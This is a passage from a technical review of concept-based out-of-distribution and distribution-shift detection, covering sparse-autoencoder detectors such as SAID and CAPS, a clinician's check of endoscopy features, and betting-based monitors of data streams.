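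On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, SAID's advantage nearly disappeared. Its average AUROC was 0.896, against 0.893 for ViM, and its FPR95 was worse, at 30.5% against 29.3%. SAID was weak on SSB-Hard, whose classes most resemble ImageNet's. Its AUROC there was 0.643, whereas a detector that used only the largest logit reached 0.725.

The choice of test sets affects this comparison. Three of the eight contain handwritten digits, small grey pictures of clothing, and medical images from COVID-19 patients, none of which look like ImageNet photographs. On the other five, the largest logit had a slightly higher average AUROC than SAID on ResNet-50 (0.843 against 0.840), and ViM had a lower average FPR95 than SAID (44.1% against 46.7%). A hospital or a car maker would probably care more about out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the training images than about handwritten digits.

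Karmacharya and colleagues tested covariate shift with corrupted photographs, photographs taken under altered lighting and camera settings, and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. SAID had the highest average AUROC on both networks, which helps only users who want the detector to flag such images.

### The two SAE detectors side by side

The experiments on both SAE detectors used a vision transformer with ImageNet as the ID data, and they share five OOD test sets. The table gives the FPR95 on each. It also includes normalised Mahalanobis distance, which uses no concepts and scales every activation vector to length 1 before computing the distance. Oh and colleagues ran this method themselves and reported the results in their supplement.

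| Test set | Oh and colleagues | SAID | Normalised Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 82.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| NINCO | 48.1% | 47.8% | 44.9% |
| iNaturalist | 17.8% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Textures | 30.4% | 20.2% | 31.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.0% | 26.9% | 25.2% |
| Average | 41.0% | 38.8% | 39.5% |

SAID's average is 2.2 percentage points lower than the first detector's, and almost all the difference comes from Textures. On the other four sets, the averages are 43.4% and 43.6%. This fits SAID's single-layer results, in which Textures is easier to separate from ImageNet at earlier layers than at the last one. The extra layers probably explain the gap better than the change from divergence to cosine similarity.

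The experiments were run separately, so small differences may come from the setup. Both papers include relative Mahalanobis distance, and its averages of 43.8% and 43.4% suggest that the setups were similar. But when Shin and Kim, two of the three researchers behind the first detector, reran normalised Mahalanobis distance for their later paper, they got an average of 41.2% instead of 39.5%. Because two runs of the same method differed by 1.7 points, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one detector is better.

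Normalised Mahalanobis distance has a lower average FPR95 than the detector of Oh and colleagues and a higher average AUROC (0.887 against 0.873). SAID's AUROC on these sets is nearly the same, at 0.889. A well-tuned distance in the original activation space thus does about as well as comparing concept profiles.

### How much the concepts contribute

SAID both added earlier layers and replaced raw activations with SAE features, so Karmacharya and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Adding earlier layers raised SAID's AUROC on every test set. It improved nearest-neighbour detection even more, on both SAE features and raw activations. Relative Mahalanobis distance gained much less and sometimes got worse.

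A good part of SAID's advantage may therefore come from information in the earlier layers that other detectors could use without any concepts. Karmacharya and colleagues reply that SAID is still more accurate than nearest neighbours in absolute terms, but the benchmark figures they cite appear to use nearest neighbours at the final layer only. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same four layers. SAID does need less storage. For ImageNet's thousand classes, it keeps 4,000 average vectors, while nearest-neighbour detection has to keep and search a large collection of training examples.

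Shin and Kim tested more directly what SAE features add. They used the decoder directions of the 16 features most active in a class to define a 16-dimensional subspace of the activation space. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance in this subspace between an input and the average of its predicted class, and added the result to the score of an existing detector. This raised the AUROC for all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks, on test sets with classes similar to ImageNet's.

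They then replaced the SAE directions with others and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven networks on these difficult test sets, with normalised Mahalanobis distance as the existing detector:

| Directions used for the added score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No added score | 0.778 |
| The class's most active SAE features | 0.797 |
| The class's principal components | 0.797 |
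| Random SAE features | 0.777 |
| Random directions | 0.777 |

Random SAE features gave no improvement, so using an SAE is not enough by itself, and the directions must matter for the class. Principal component analysis finds equally useful directions without an SAE, and it gave the best result on five of the seven networks. The SAE was more consistent, since it was never more than 0.9 percentage points behind the best alternative, while the principal components were up to 1.9 points behind.

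Shin and Kim conclude only that the SAE is a convenient geometric tool, and they don't claim that people can interpret its features. They do point out that related classes can share features, because the features of every class come from the same dictionary, and this could help with explanations. The main features of the 118 dog breeds in ImageNet overlapped between 2.7 and 8.9 times as much as those of random groups of classes. Principal components computed separately for each class have no such common dictionary.

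This experiment used the directions of the SAE features, not their sparse activations, so it does not show how much the features contribute to the two profile detectors. Computing the same class averages and similarities from raw activations or principal components would help show this. For now, the results suggest that a detector can use SAE features without losing accuracy, but they give little reason to think that the features make it accurate. The case for using SAE features therefore depends mostly on whether they produce good explanations.

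### Naming the features and checking the names

Unlike Oh and colleagues, Karmacharya and colleagues named their features. GPT-5.5 wrote each name from the images that activated the feature most strongly. The prompt included three sample answers, including "spiders on a spider web" and "vibrant yellow and orange colors". Features in later layers tended to get more abstract names than those in earlier layers.

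Karmacharya and colleagues then tested whether the labels fit new images, using 200 ID images from 40 classes, 200 images with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. For each image, they took the labels of the three most active features at each of the four layers, up to twelve labels in total. GPT-5.5 judged whether each label could apply to the image. They call the share of accepted labels "concept agreement".

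Agreement was higher for ID images than for either kind of OOD image, and the gap was larger at later layers. This is some evidence that the labels are meaningful, because the judge should have accepted labels unrelated to what the features respond to about equally often for all three groups. The result also makes sense because an SAE can only use ID features to describe an unfamiliar object.

The test's design makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 both wrote the labels and judged them, so a misunderstanding in the first step could carry over into the second. It was also told that labels might be abstract and that it should reject one only if it was clearly wrong. This leniency applied to ID and OOD images alike, so it can't easily explain why the ID images scored higher. But it does favour vague labels such as "grid or mesh-like patterns", which could apply to a fence, a window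 or a woven basket, over specific ones such as "giant pandas".

Vague labels might also explain part of the difference between layers. If features in earlier layers have labels for colours and patterns, the judge could accept many of them for OOD images too. The gap between in-distribution and OOD images would then be small even if the network represented them quite differently. Testing the judge on labels from randomly chosen features would show how often it accepts a label by chance at each layer. Karmacharya and colleagues warn against reading the pattern causally, since a mismatch at a later layer may result from differences that arose in earlier ones.

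They also report the share of layers at which the judge accepted at least one of the three labels. This criterion is easier to meet. If the judge accepted each label independently with a probability of 0.4, it would accept at least one of three in 78% of cases.

For explaining detection, the test's main limitation is that it grouped images by their source, not by whether SAID accepted or flagged them. It also used the most active features, which may not be the ones that lowered the score. In the earlier example, the flat input's first feature was still its most active, but the similarity was low mainly because that feature was weak relative to the class average. A list of the most active features would include it without showing that it was too weak. Since cosine similarity is a sum over features, SAID could instead list the features whose terms fall furthest below their usual values for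 the class. A human or automated judge could then check whether those features are missing from the image.

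## A medical imaging detector checked by a clinician

The SAE detectors for everyday photographs either left their features unnamed or relied on a language model to name them. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a detector for medical images and asked a clinician to look at what its features respond to. Their method, class-conditioned activation perturbation (CAPS), adds the typical features of the predicted class to the network's activations and measures how much the classifier reacts, rather than comparing the input's features with a stored profile.

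### Pushing an input towards its predicted class

CAPS works on a vision transformer that someone has already trained to classify the images:

1. Train an SAE on the summary tokens at the final layer, using ID training images and the penalty version of the loss.
2. For each class, average every feature's activation over the training images and select the 20 features with the highest averages.
3. Add up the decoder directions of these 20 features and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the class vector $v_c$.
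4. For a new input with summary token $h$, find the predicted class $c$ and replace $h$ with $h + \beta v_c$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the push.
5. Run the rest of the network on the changed token. Flag the input if the logit of class $c$ rises by more than a threshold.

Chhetri and colleagues expect ID inputs to react less than OOD inputs because of layer normalisation, a step between the transformer's final layer and its classifier. It subtracts the mean of an activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which discards the activation's length and keeps its direction. If an activation already points along the class vector, the push only makes it longer, and layer normalisation undoes the change. If it points elsewhere, the push turns it towards the class vector, which usually raises the logit.

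This two-dimensional example uses scaling to length 1 in place of layer normalisation. The class vector is $(1, 0)$, and the logit is five times the first coordinate after scaling. An activation of $(10, 0)$ has a logit of 5. A push with $\beta = 2$ changes the activation to $(12, 0)$ and leaves the logit at 5. An activation of $(6, 8)$ has a logit of 3. The same push changes it to $(8, 8)$ and raises the logit to 3.54.

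For small pushes, the change in the logit is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_c \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma(h)} \Big[ w_c \cdot v_c - (u \cdot v_c)(u \cdot w_c) \Big],$$

where $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$, $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $h$, and $u$ is the activation after subtracting its average entry and scaling to length 1. (The full formula has a correction that vanishes if the entries of $w_c$ or $v_c$ average zero.) When $u$ equals $v_c$, the two terms in the brackets cancel and the logit does not move.

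### What the argument assumes

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only when the push is small compared with the activation. In the example, with the length of 10 in place of $\sigma(h)$, it gives a rise of 0.64 instead of 0.54. A very large $\beta$ would align every activation with $v_c$ and give them all the same logit. The score would then be a constant minus the original logit, and CAPS would rank the inputs of a class exactly as their logits do. The detector measures the actual change, so only the explanation of why it works depends on the approximation.

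The derivation does not guarantee that ID inputs are better aligned with the class vector than OOD inputs. Chhetri and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between inputs and the class vector on three datasets. It was typically higher for ID images on all three.

The factor $1/\sigma(h)$ also makes an OOD input react half as strongly if its entries vary twice as much, whatever its direction. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied a related quantity, the length of the features that enter the final classifier. In several ImageNet networks, this length varied strongly within and between classes, and OOD images did not reliably have shorter features. CAPS could therefore treat a difference in scale as a difference in concepts.

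The classifier's overconfidence also still partly affects the score. Apart from constants, $u \cdot w_c$ is the original logit. If two inputs have the same positive alignment, the one with the higher logit reacts less, so CAPS also tends to score an OOD image as more in-distribution when the classifier labels it very confidently.

### Unseen diseases in three kinds of image

Chhetri and colleagues created OOD data by leaving some classes out of training:

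| Dataset | ID classes | OOD classes | ID training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | Normal retina, abnormal new blood vessels | Diabetic swelling, drusen (fatty deposits) | 63,520 |
| Histopathology (stained bowel tissue) | Fat, background, debris, lymphocytes, mucus, smooth muscle, normal lining | Tumour tissue, connective tissue around tumours | 75,237 |
| Endoscopy | Three healthy landmarks: the caecum, the pylorus and the Z-line | Oesophagitis, polyps, ulcerative colitis, and two stages of polyp removal | 2,400 |

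This task is more realistic than telling animals from scenes, because the known and unknown classes come from the same kind of examination. But the experiments test only semantic shift, not covariate shift, such as that caused by a new scanner or a different hospital's staining procedure.

The table shows AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets, for CAPS and four of the twelve detectors that Chhetri and colleagues compared it with:

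| Detector | Retinal scans | Histopathology | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 0.937 (24.8%) | 0.953 (23.2%) | 0.796 (55.4%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 (28.5%) | 0.935 (26.4%) | 0.841 (40.7%) |
| ViM | 0.898 (28.7%) | 0.936 (25.7%) | 0.826 (40.7%) |
| NECO | 0.848 (36.4%) | 0.947 (23.8%) | 0.600 (71.9%) |
| Largest logit | 0.838 (38.1%) | 0.934 (23.8%) | 0.636 (67.9%) |

CAPS clearly outperforms the other methods on retinal scans, but it would still pass about a quarter of the scans with an unseen disease as in-distribution. On histopathology, its lead over NECO, which uses the geometry of the activations, is only 0.006, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of how much results vary between training runs.

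CAPS beats the largest logit on all three datasets, so the push adds information that the logit lacks. It is unclear whether the direction has to come from an SAE. Chhetri and colleagues did not test the class's average activation or its principal components as the class vector, and Shin and Kim found that principal components were about as useful as SAE directions on ImageNet. Chhetri and colleagues also did not include the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein found consistently better than the plain version.

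The histopathology result needs particular caution because the tissue classes differ in colour and compression artefacts. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, trained a simple classifier on only the average red, green and blue of each image, and it identified the correct tissue class, out of nine, 54% of the time. Using a full colour histogram raised accuracy to 82% overall and 90% for tumour tissue, one of the two classes that CAPS has to flag. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, tried several ways of standardising the colours, but none completely removed the differences between tissues. A detector could therefore do well on this dataset by responding to colour, without learning any concept of what a tumour looks like.

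### Why endoscopy went worse

Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weak endoscopy result to a lack of data. The SAE had only 800 images per class from which to learn features specific to each landmark. They had first trained it on a much larger collection of endoscopy images, but they think this did not make up for the shortage.

Their supporting evidence comes from varying the number of features per class and the strength of the push in CAPS. Performance stayed largely stable on retinal scans and histopathology but fluctuated on endoscopy, as one would expect if the endoscopy class vectors were poor. This sensitivity is also a practical problem, because a hospital with few images is unlikely to have OOD examples for choosing the settings.

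*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier detector from an overlapping team, suggests that the concepts are only part of the problem. It used the same division of the endoscopy images into ID and OOD classes, but a different transformer. Like the method of Dreyer and colleagues, it builds class profiles of neuron relevance, using the last layer before the classifier. It measures the distance from an input's relevance pattern to the nearest profile, adds a term for the relevance of the classifier's constant offsets, and multiplies the sum by the total activation of the least relevant neurons, which may carry signs of unfamiliar content.

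The AUROCs on endoscopy differ greatly between the two papers:

| Detector | 2025 transformer | 2026 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.945 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.939 | 0.826 |
| NERO | 0.927 | 0.766 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.871 | 0.510 |

None of these four detectors uses an SAE, yet all did much worse on the second network, so poor concepts cannot explain the overall drop. They may explain why CAPS trails Mahalanobis distance by 0.045. Retraining the retinal system on 800 images per class would show how much the amount of data matters.

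NERO transferred poorly to other kinds of medical image. A reviewer asked whether its extra term for the constant offsets would help outside endoscopy, and Chhetri and colleagues replied that they expected similar trends. In the 2026 comparison, NERO's AUROC on histopathology was 0.744, while every other detector reached at least 0.887. That figure is for the complete score, so it does not show whether the extra term caused the poor result.

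### What the clinician saw

NERO explains a decision with heatmaps. For each ID class, the 2025 paper selects the four most relevant neurons and shows which parts of an image made them relevant. On ID images the maps focus on anatomical landmarks, and on OOD images they are fainter and more diffuse. The maps show a doctor which parts of the image influenced the decision, but the doctor still has to guess what in those parts mattered. The researchers also interpreted the maps themselves.

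For CAPS, Chhetri and colleagues took the 20 features behind each class vector and gathered the 20 validation images that activated each feature most strongly. They also selected outliers, which were OOD images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the same class even though the feature was almost inactive. They then asked a blinded outside clinical expert to describe what the images in a cluster had in common and to pick out any that did not belong.

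The expert consistently found shared patterns. Some were anatomical, such as the opening of the pylorus or the appendiceal orifice, where the appendix joins the bowel. Others were traces of bile or stool. The expert also picked out the OOD images and noted that they lacked the features typical of the class.

The clinician's descriptions are better evidence that the concepts are meaningful than a language model's approval of its own labels, because the clinician knows what these images should contain. At least one concept, the appendiceal orifice, is also medically relevant. It is one of the main features doctors use to recognise the caecum, according to *Kvasir*, Simula's page for the endoscopy dataset.

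But a pattern can be easy to recognise and still be a poor reason for a decision. Stool may be common in photographs of the caecum, but an image of a clean caecum should not count as unfamiliar. A more obvious problem is the green inset in some of the dataset's images, which shows the position of the endoscope and which Simula advises handling with care. The inset appears in example images of both the caecum, an ID class here, and polyps, an OOD class. If a feature responded to the inset, a clinician could name it immediately, but it would make some polyps look like a normal caecum to the detector.

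Chhetri and colleagues report the check only qualitatively, without giving the number of clusters the expert saw or how often the expert found no pattern. The published examples show four ID images beside one OOD image. If the expert saw them this way, they would pick the outlier by chance one time in five, so the number of attempts matters. The instructions also implied there was something to find. Showing the expert clusters of randomly chosen images from the same class would have tested how often an expert finds a shared pattern anyway. Only one expert took part, so the check can't show whether another clinician would describe the clusters the same way.

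Other medical studies show how to quantify such a check. For *CytoSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to images of blood cells, one expert judged 50 features drawn at random from groups of strongly activated ones, so the sample did not depend on which features looked convincing. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested descriptions of 100 features from each of two networks for CT and MRI scans. A model ranked five candidate descriptions for each feature and put the right one first for 70 features of one network and 83 of the other, but Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, score descriptions of features in medical text by whether they predict when a feature will be active on a new text. A clinician could do the same with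 images by reading a description such as "opening of the pylorus" and predicting which new images should activate the feature.

The choice of outliers limits the check more than the number of experts does. Chhetri and colleagues point out that the expert's choices match the low activation of the features, but they had selected the outliers for low activation. The outliers also came from other classes, and a clinician can tell a polyp from a pylorus without knowing anything about the SAE, so picking out the polyp does not show that the feature represents the difference. Showing the expert ID images with low activation would test whether it does. If the feature represents the opening of the pylorus, the expert should find the opening hidden or out of view in those images.

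The clinician checked individual features, but CAPS adds 20 of them together and outputs one number, so a flag does not show which feature was missing. Since the class vector is a sum, one could split its alignment with an input into 20 parts and show a doctor the smallest, but the clinician did not evaluate such explanations.

The images the detector got wrong might be the most useful for a further check. CAPS wrongly accepted 55% of the OOD endoscopy images. If its concepts explain those decisions, a clinician should be able to find something in the images that resembles the landmark the classifier named.

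## Detecting shifts in whole datasets and data streams

The detectors described so far judge one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose the share of a hospital's scans that come from patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30%. No single scan is unusual, but a classifier that makes more errors on older patients will become less accurate overall. Detecting the change requires comparing a batch of recent scans with a reference set and testing whether both came from the same distribution.

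Larger batches reveal smaller changes. If the true share is still 20%, the share in a batch of 100 scans typically differs from it by about 4 percentage points, so a share of 30% is suspicious but could still be chance. In a batch of 1,000 scans, the typical difference is only 1.3 points, and a share of 30% would leave almost no doubt that the true share has changed. A monitor that compares how often each concept occurs in the two sets can also report what changed.

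### One test per concept

Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, introduced an early method of this kind, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD). It uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone:

1. Train the concept predictor on images that have a label for every concept.
2. Run it on held-out reference images and on the new images.
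3. For each concept, test whether the predictions have the same distribution in both sets.
4. Report a shift if at least one concept differs significantly after correcting for the number of tests.
5. Rank the concepts by their concept shift score, $t_i / \sum_l t_l$, where $t_i$ is the test statistic of concept $i$.

The correction in step 4 matters because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With five independent concepts, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each concept is tested at 1% and the overall chance falls to 4.9%.

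Wijaya and colleagues used two collections of computer-generated images. dSprites contains white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position, and the classifier had to identify the shape. 3dshapes contains coloured objects in a room, and the classifier had to identify the combination of shape and size. The concept predictor was perfect on all 3dshapes concepts. On dSprites, it was perfect for shape and size but only 52% accurate for rotation, which has 40 possible values.

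They compared CBSD with tests on the outputs of an ordinary classifier, on principal components and on random projections. When they changed the distribution of sizes or positions in dSprites, tests on the classifier's predicted classes never detected the change, however many images they used. The classifier had learned to recognise shapes, which doesn't require keeping information about size. When they removed images of one shape, tests on the classifier's outputs detected the shift, but tests on principal components and random projections did not. CBSD detected both kinds of change.

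Its rankings were usually right too. Size ranked highest when the sizes had changed, and the two position concepts ranked highest when the images had moved. But random noise affected every dSprites concept, size and rotation most. Noise doesn't resize or rotate anything, so a user who took the ranking literally would look for the wrong cause. The vocabulary had no concept for noise, so the shift could show up only as errors in predicting the concepts it did have.

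The concept shift score is also flawed because it is relative, so the scores add up to 1 even if nothing has changed. In the version of CBSD that uses chi-squared tests, the statistic tends to be larger for concepts with more possible values. Without any shift, it averages 39 for rotation and 2 for shape. The score doesn't adjust for this difference, though the significance test does.

CBSD's main limitation is that it learns its concepts from labels. The program that drew the images also supplied these labels, but someone would have to label real photographs by hand. The comparison also favoured CBSD, because many of the simulated shifts changed the concepts it had learned from these labels, which the other methods never received.

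### Using words instead of concept labels

Models such as CLIP can remove the need for these annotations. CLIP learned from captioned images to place pictures and text in one space, so the text "yellow" has a direction there. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites each image's position as a weighted combination of a few words from a fixed vocabulary. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights for "yellow" and "convertible" closely followed the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles from year to year.

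In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) repeated the car experiment with parts of the network itself. In the convolutional version of CLIP, a final attention layer combines the last layer's neurons through several parallel units called heads. The output is a sum of contributions, one from each neuron-head pair. Each pair contributes almost entirely along a single direction. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced every contribution with its approximation along that direction, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. Because a pair has a single main direction, they could label it by finding the words with the most similar directions.

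To track a concept, they took the five pairs closest to its word and measured how much of the output came from them. The correlation with the true labels was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Both figures are point-biserial correlations, which compare a yes-or-no label with a continuous number, averaged over the years. They are probably better evidence of how well the pairs pick out yellow cars within a year than of how well the pairs track the trend.

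Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things, and the method covers only the last layer. More importantly, Bu and Gandelsman chose the two words in advance. Their experiment shows that CLIP can track a concept someone already suspects, but not that it can identify which of thousands of concepts has changed.

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) searches for the change automatically. It runs two image sets through CLIP and an SAE, then ranks every feature by how much its distribution differs between the sets. It names each feature after the English words closest to the feature's direction. In one test, both sets contained photographs of dogs, but one set included some dogs with surfboards and the other included some with motorcycles. The photographs with surfboards or motorcycles made up between 5% and 50% of their set.

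Flora and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the suggested words were to the right answer, with 1 meaning identical. Their method averaged 0.548, compared with 0.298 for VisDiff, which captions a sample of images and asks a language model to summarise the differences. VisDiff did worse when the distinguishing images were rare, presumably because a small sample often missed them. The similarity scores are hard to interpret. For example, "pasture" scored 0.58 when the answer was "horse", although it is a sensible clue rather than the object that had changed. In a stricter test, the exact word was among the top five suggestions only 24% of the time.

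Flora and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, to catch differences for which the SAE has no feature. They captioned the ten most typical images of each set and had a language model describe how the sets differed. Combining these suggestions with the SAE's raised the score to 0.678.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly compare collections of text by measuring the share of documents in which each SAE feature is active. They found, for example, that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. With 65,536 features, some will differ between any two collections by chance, so ranking features by their differences is not enough to show that anything has changed. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check how often each suggested property occurred. This helps,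 but the method's false-alarm rate is still unknown.

### Betting that a stream has changed

False alarms are harder to control in a data stream because the monitor tests repeatedly. A daily test at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about once every 20 days even if nothing changes. Standard methods control the false alarm rate by fixing what to measure before anyone knows what will change. A narrow measure may miss the change, while a broad one takes longer to detect it.

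Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the measure change as data arrive. Their monitor plays a betting game. Before each observation $X_t$, it uses past data to choose a function $f_t$ that it expects to be higher after the change than before. The return on the bet is

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i),$$

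where $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ are calibration examples collected before monitoring began. The monitor's wealth starts at zero and follows the rule

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$, set to 0.5 in the experiments, limits the size of the bet. The added 1 is a new dollar staked at every step, since the change could begin at any time. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches a threshold.

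Suppose 52% of the restaurant reviews in a stream mention the ambience, and $f_t$ is 1 for those reviews and 0 for the rest. A review that mentions the ambience gives a return of 0.48 and multiplies the wealth by 1.24, while any other review gives a return of $-0.52$ and multiplies it by 0.74. Before any change, the average factor is $0.52 \times 1.24 + 0.48 \times 0.74 = 1$, so betting gains nothing on average. If the share of mentions rises to 88%, the average factor becomes 1.18, and the expected wealth passes 300 within 24 reviews.

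#### Why the wealth controls false alarms

As long as nothing has changed, the expected return is zero whatever function the monitor chooses. The expected wealth therefore grows only by the dollar added at each step, so the expected wealth at a false alarm equals the expected number of steps taken to reach it. The wealth at an alarm is at least the threshold, so with a threshold of 300, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 300 observations. Some false alarms will come earlier, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

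A poor choice of function delays detection but doesn't cause extra false alarms. If the monitor bets on mentions of parking and these stay as common as before, its wealth doesn't grow. But the monitor must choose $f_t$ without looking at $X_t$ or the calibration examples, because otherwise it could pick a winning question for every review.

The guarantee is exact only if the true average of $f_t$ before the change is known. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from 30 calibration examples and prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the number of examples grows. With 30, the error can be considerable. In about one calibration set in eight, 12 or fewer of the reviews would mention the ambience. If 12 did, the estimate would be 40% instead of 52%, and wealth would grow by an average of 6% per review even without any change in the data. Further monitoring would not correct the error, because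 the method reuses the same 30 examples.

In simulations without a change, the average wait was still at least as long as intended in every setting except the one that combined only 10 calibration examples with a target of 10,000 observations. Zhou and colleagues also ran change-free streams of real reviews and bird photographs, but not with the language-model version described below, which was too expensive to run as often. They argue that the result also applies to this version because the language model only chooses what to measure.

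#### Letting a language model choose the concepts

One version of the monitor uses GPT-4.1-mini to find concepts worth betting on:

1. The language model lists key phrases for every past observation.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the phrases into topics, and a statistical procedure estimates when the stream changed and which topics changed most.
3. The language model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the review mention the ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?"
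4. The language model answers each question for every past observation. The statistical procedure then estimates the time of the change again and selects at most four concepts.

A simple classifier learns to tell the observations before the estimated change from those after it, and its output serves as $f_t$.

The statistical procedure tries different times for the change and different small sets $A$ of concepts, and picks the combination that maximises

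$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2} \left\| \bar{c}_{A,\text{before}} - \bar{c}_{A,\text{after}} \right\|^2 - |A|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations before and after the proposed change, $\bar{c}_A$ holds the average answers for the selected concepts, and $|A|$ is the number of concepts selected. The procedure first rescales the answers to have a variance of 1. Without a change, each concept would then add 1 to the first term on average, and the penalty cancels this out.

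With 50 observations on each side, a concept whose average moves by 0.8 standard deviations adds $25 \times 0.64 = 16$, more than the penalty of 1. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations adds only 0.25, so the procedure leaves that concept out. If all 384 numbers of a text embedding were used, chance differences would add about 384 in total, and this total would typically vary by 28, so a change that adds 16 could easily go unnoticed. Selecting a few concepts therefore helps locate the change as well as describe it.

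#### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared this version with monitors that learned from raw embeddings or SAE features, with an ensemble of the language-model and embedding versions, and with several fixed monitors:

| Stream | Change | Two fastest learning monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model concepts, then ensemble |
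| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then language-model concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model concepts |
| Clinical notes | Update to the AI that drafts them | Ensemble and embeddings |

For the reviews, the monitor using language-model concepts detected the change only slightly more slowly than one that knew the change's true direction in the embedding space. A fixed monitor that used a written description of ambience was slow, even though the description was written with knowledge of what would change. Turning a description into a useful direction is evidently difficult. The SAE version was never among the two fastest, but it had only 32 features, so we can conclude little about larger SAEs from this result.

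The clinical notes came from a rheumatology department where doctors edit notes drafted by an AI system. Each observation recorded the doctor's edits to one draft. The vendor's update changed the drafts in many ways at once, and embeddings are better suited to detecting such a shift than a handful of concepts. But the hospital's AI team learned more about what had happened from the concepts. In one stream, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%. Doctors had also reported that the new drafts contained less unnecessary information.

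The evidence on accuracy was less consistent. Doctors reported more precise medication information, but in one stream, edits that corrected errors such as wrong medication orders or clinician names rose from 54% to 74%. A broad question about accuracy can combine changes that go in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a concept may only occur alongside the real cause of a shift.

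The language model must stay the same throughout. If the provider replaced it without notice, its answers could change and trigger an alarm even though the stream had not changed. Each new question can extend the vocabulary, but the method learns concepts to describe the change in the stream. Adapting a classifier's own concept set afterwards is a separate task.

### Changes that the inputs do not show

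Comparing whole batches of inputs cannot reveal a change in the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ that leaves the input distribution $p(x)$ the same, such as a hospital revising its criteria for a diagnosis. Anything a monitor computes from inputs alone, including every concept score, has the same distribution before and after the change, so the monitor raises alarms equally often. Better concepts or more data do not help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this limit for models that rank shares, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that simulated changes of this kind left all its monitoring metrics unchanged.

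Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) show in *When to Trust a PFN* that a lot of damage can go unnoticed. They monitor TabPFN, a network that reads a labelled table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. To detect a shift, they briefly train the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on labelled reference rows. This is easier when the batch is unlike the reference data, so success is a sign of a shift.

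In one experiment, they swapped the labels of the new rows, for example by turning every "yes" into "no", and left the inputs alone. In another, they changed how common each class was. The table shows the AUROC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones on four of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | No shift | Class frequencies changed | Labels swapped | Accuracy change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
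| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | −98 points |
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | −65 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −83 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −87 points |

Swapping the labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift level on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs. This result follows from the argument above, so the experiment only illustrates that argument. Changing the class frequencies barely affected accuracy, but the detector detected the change on seven datasets, because a different mix of classes usually changes the inputs too.

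An alarm does not indicate how much harm a shift does. On a credit dataset where a natural shift lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points, the TabPFN version of the detector raised an alarm on nearly every batch. Knowing which concepts moved can help a person judge whether a shift matters, but finding the errors requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

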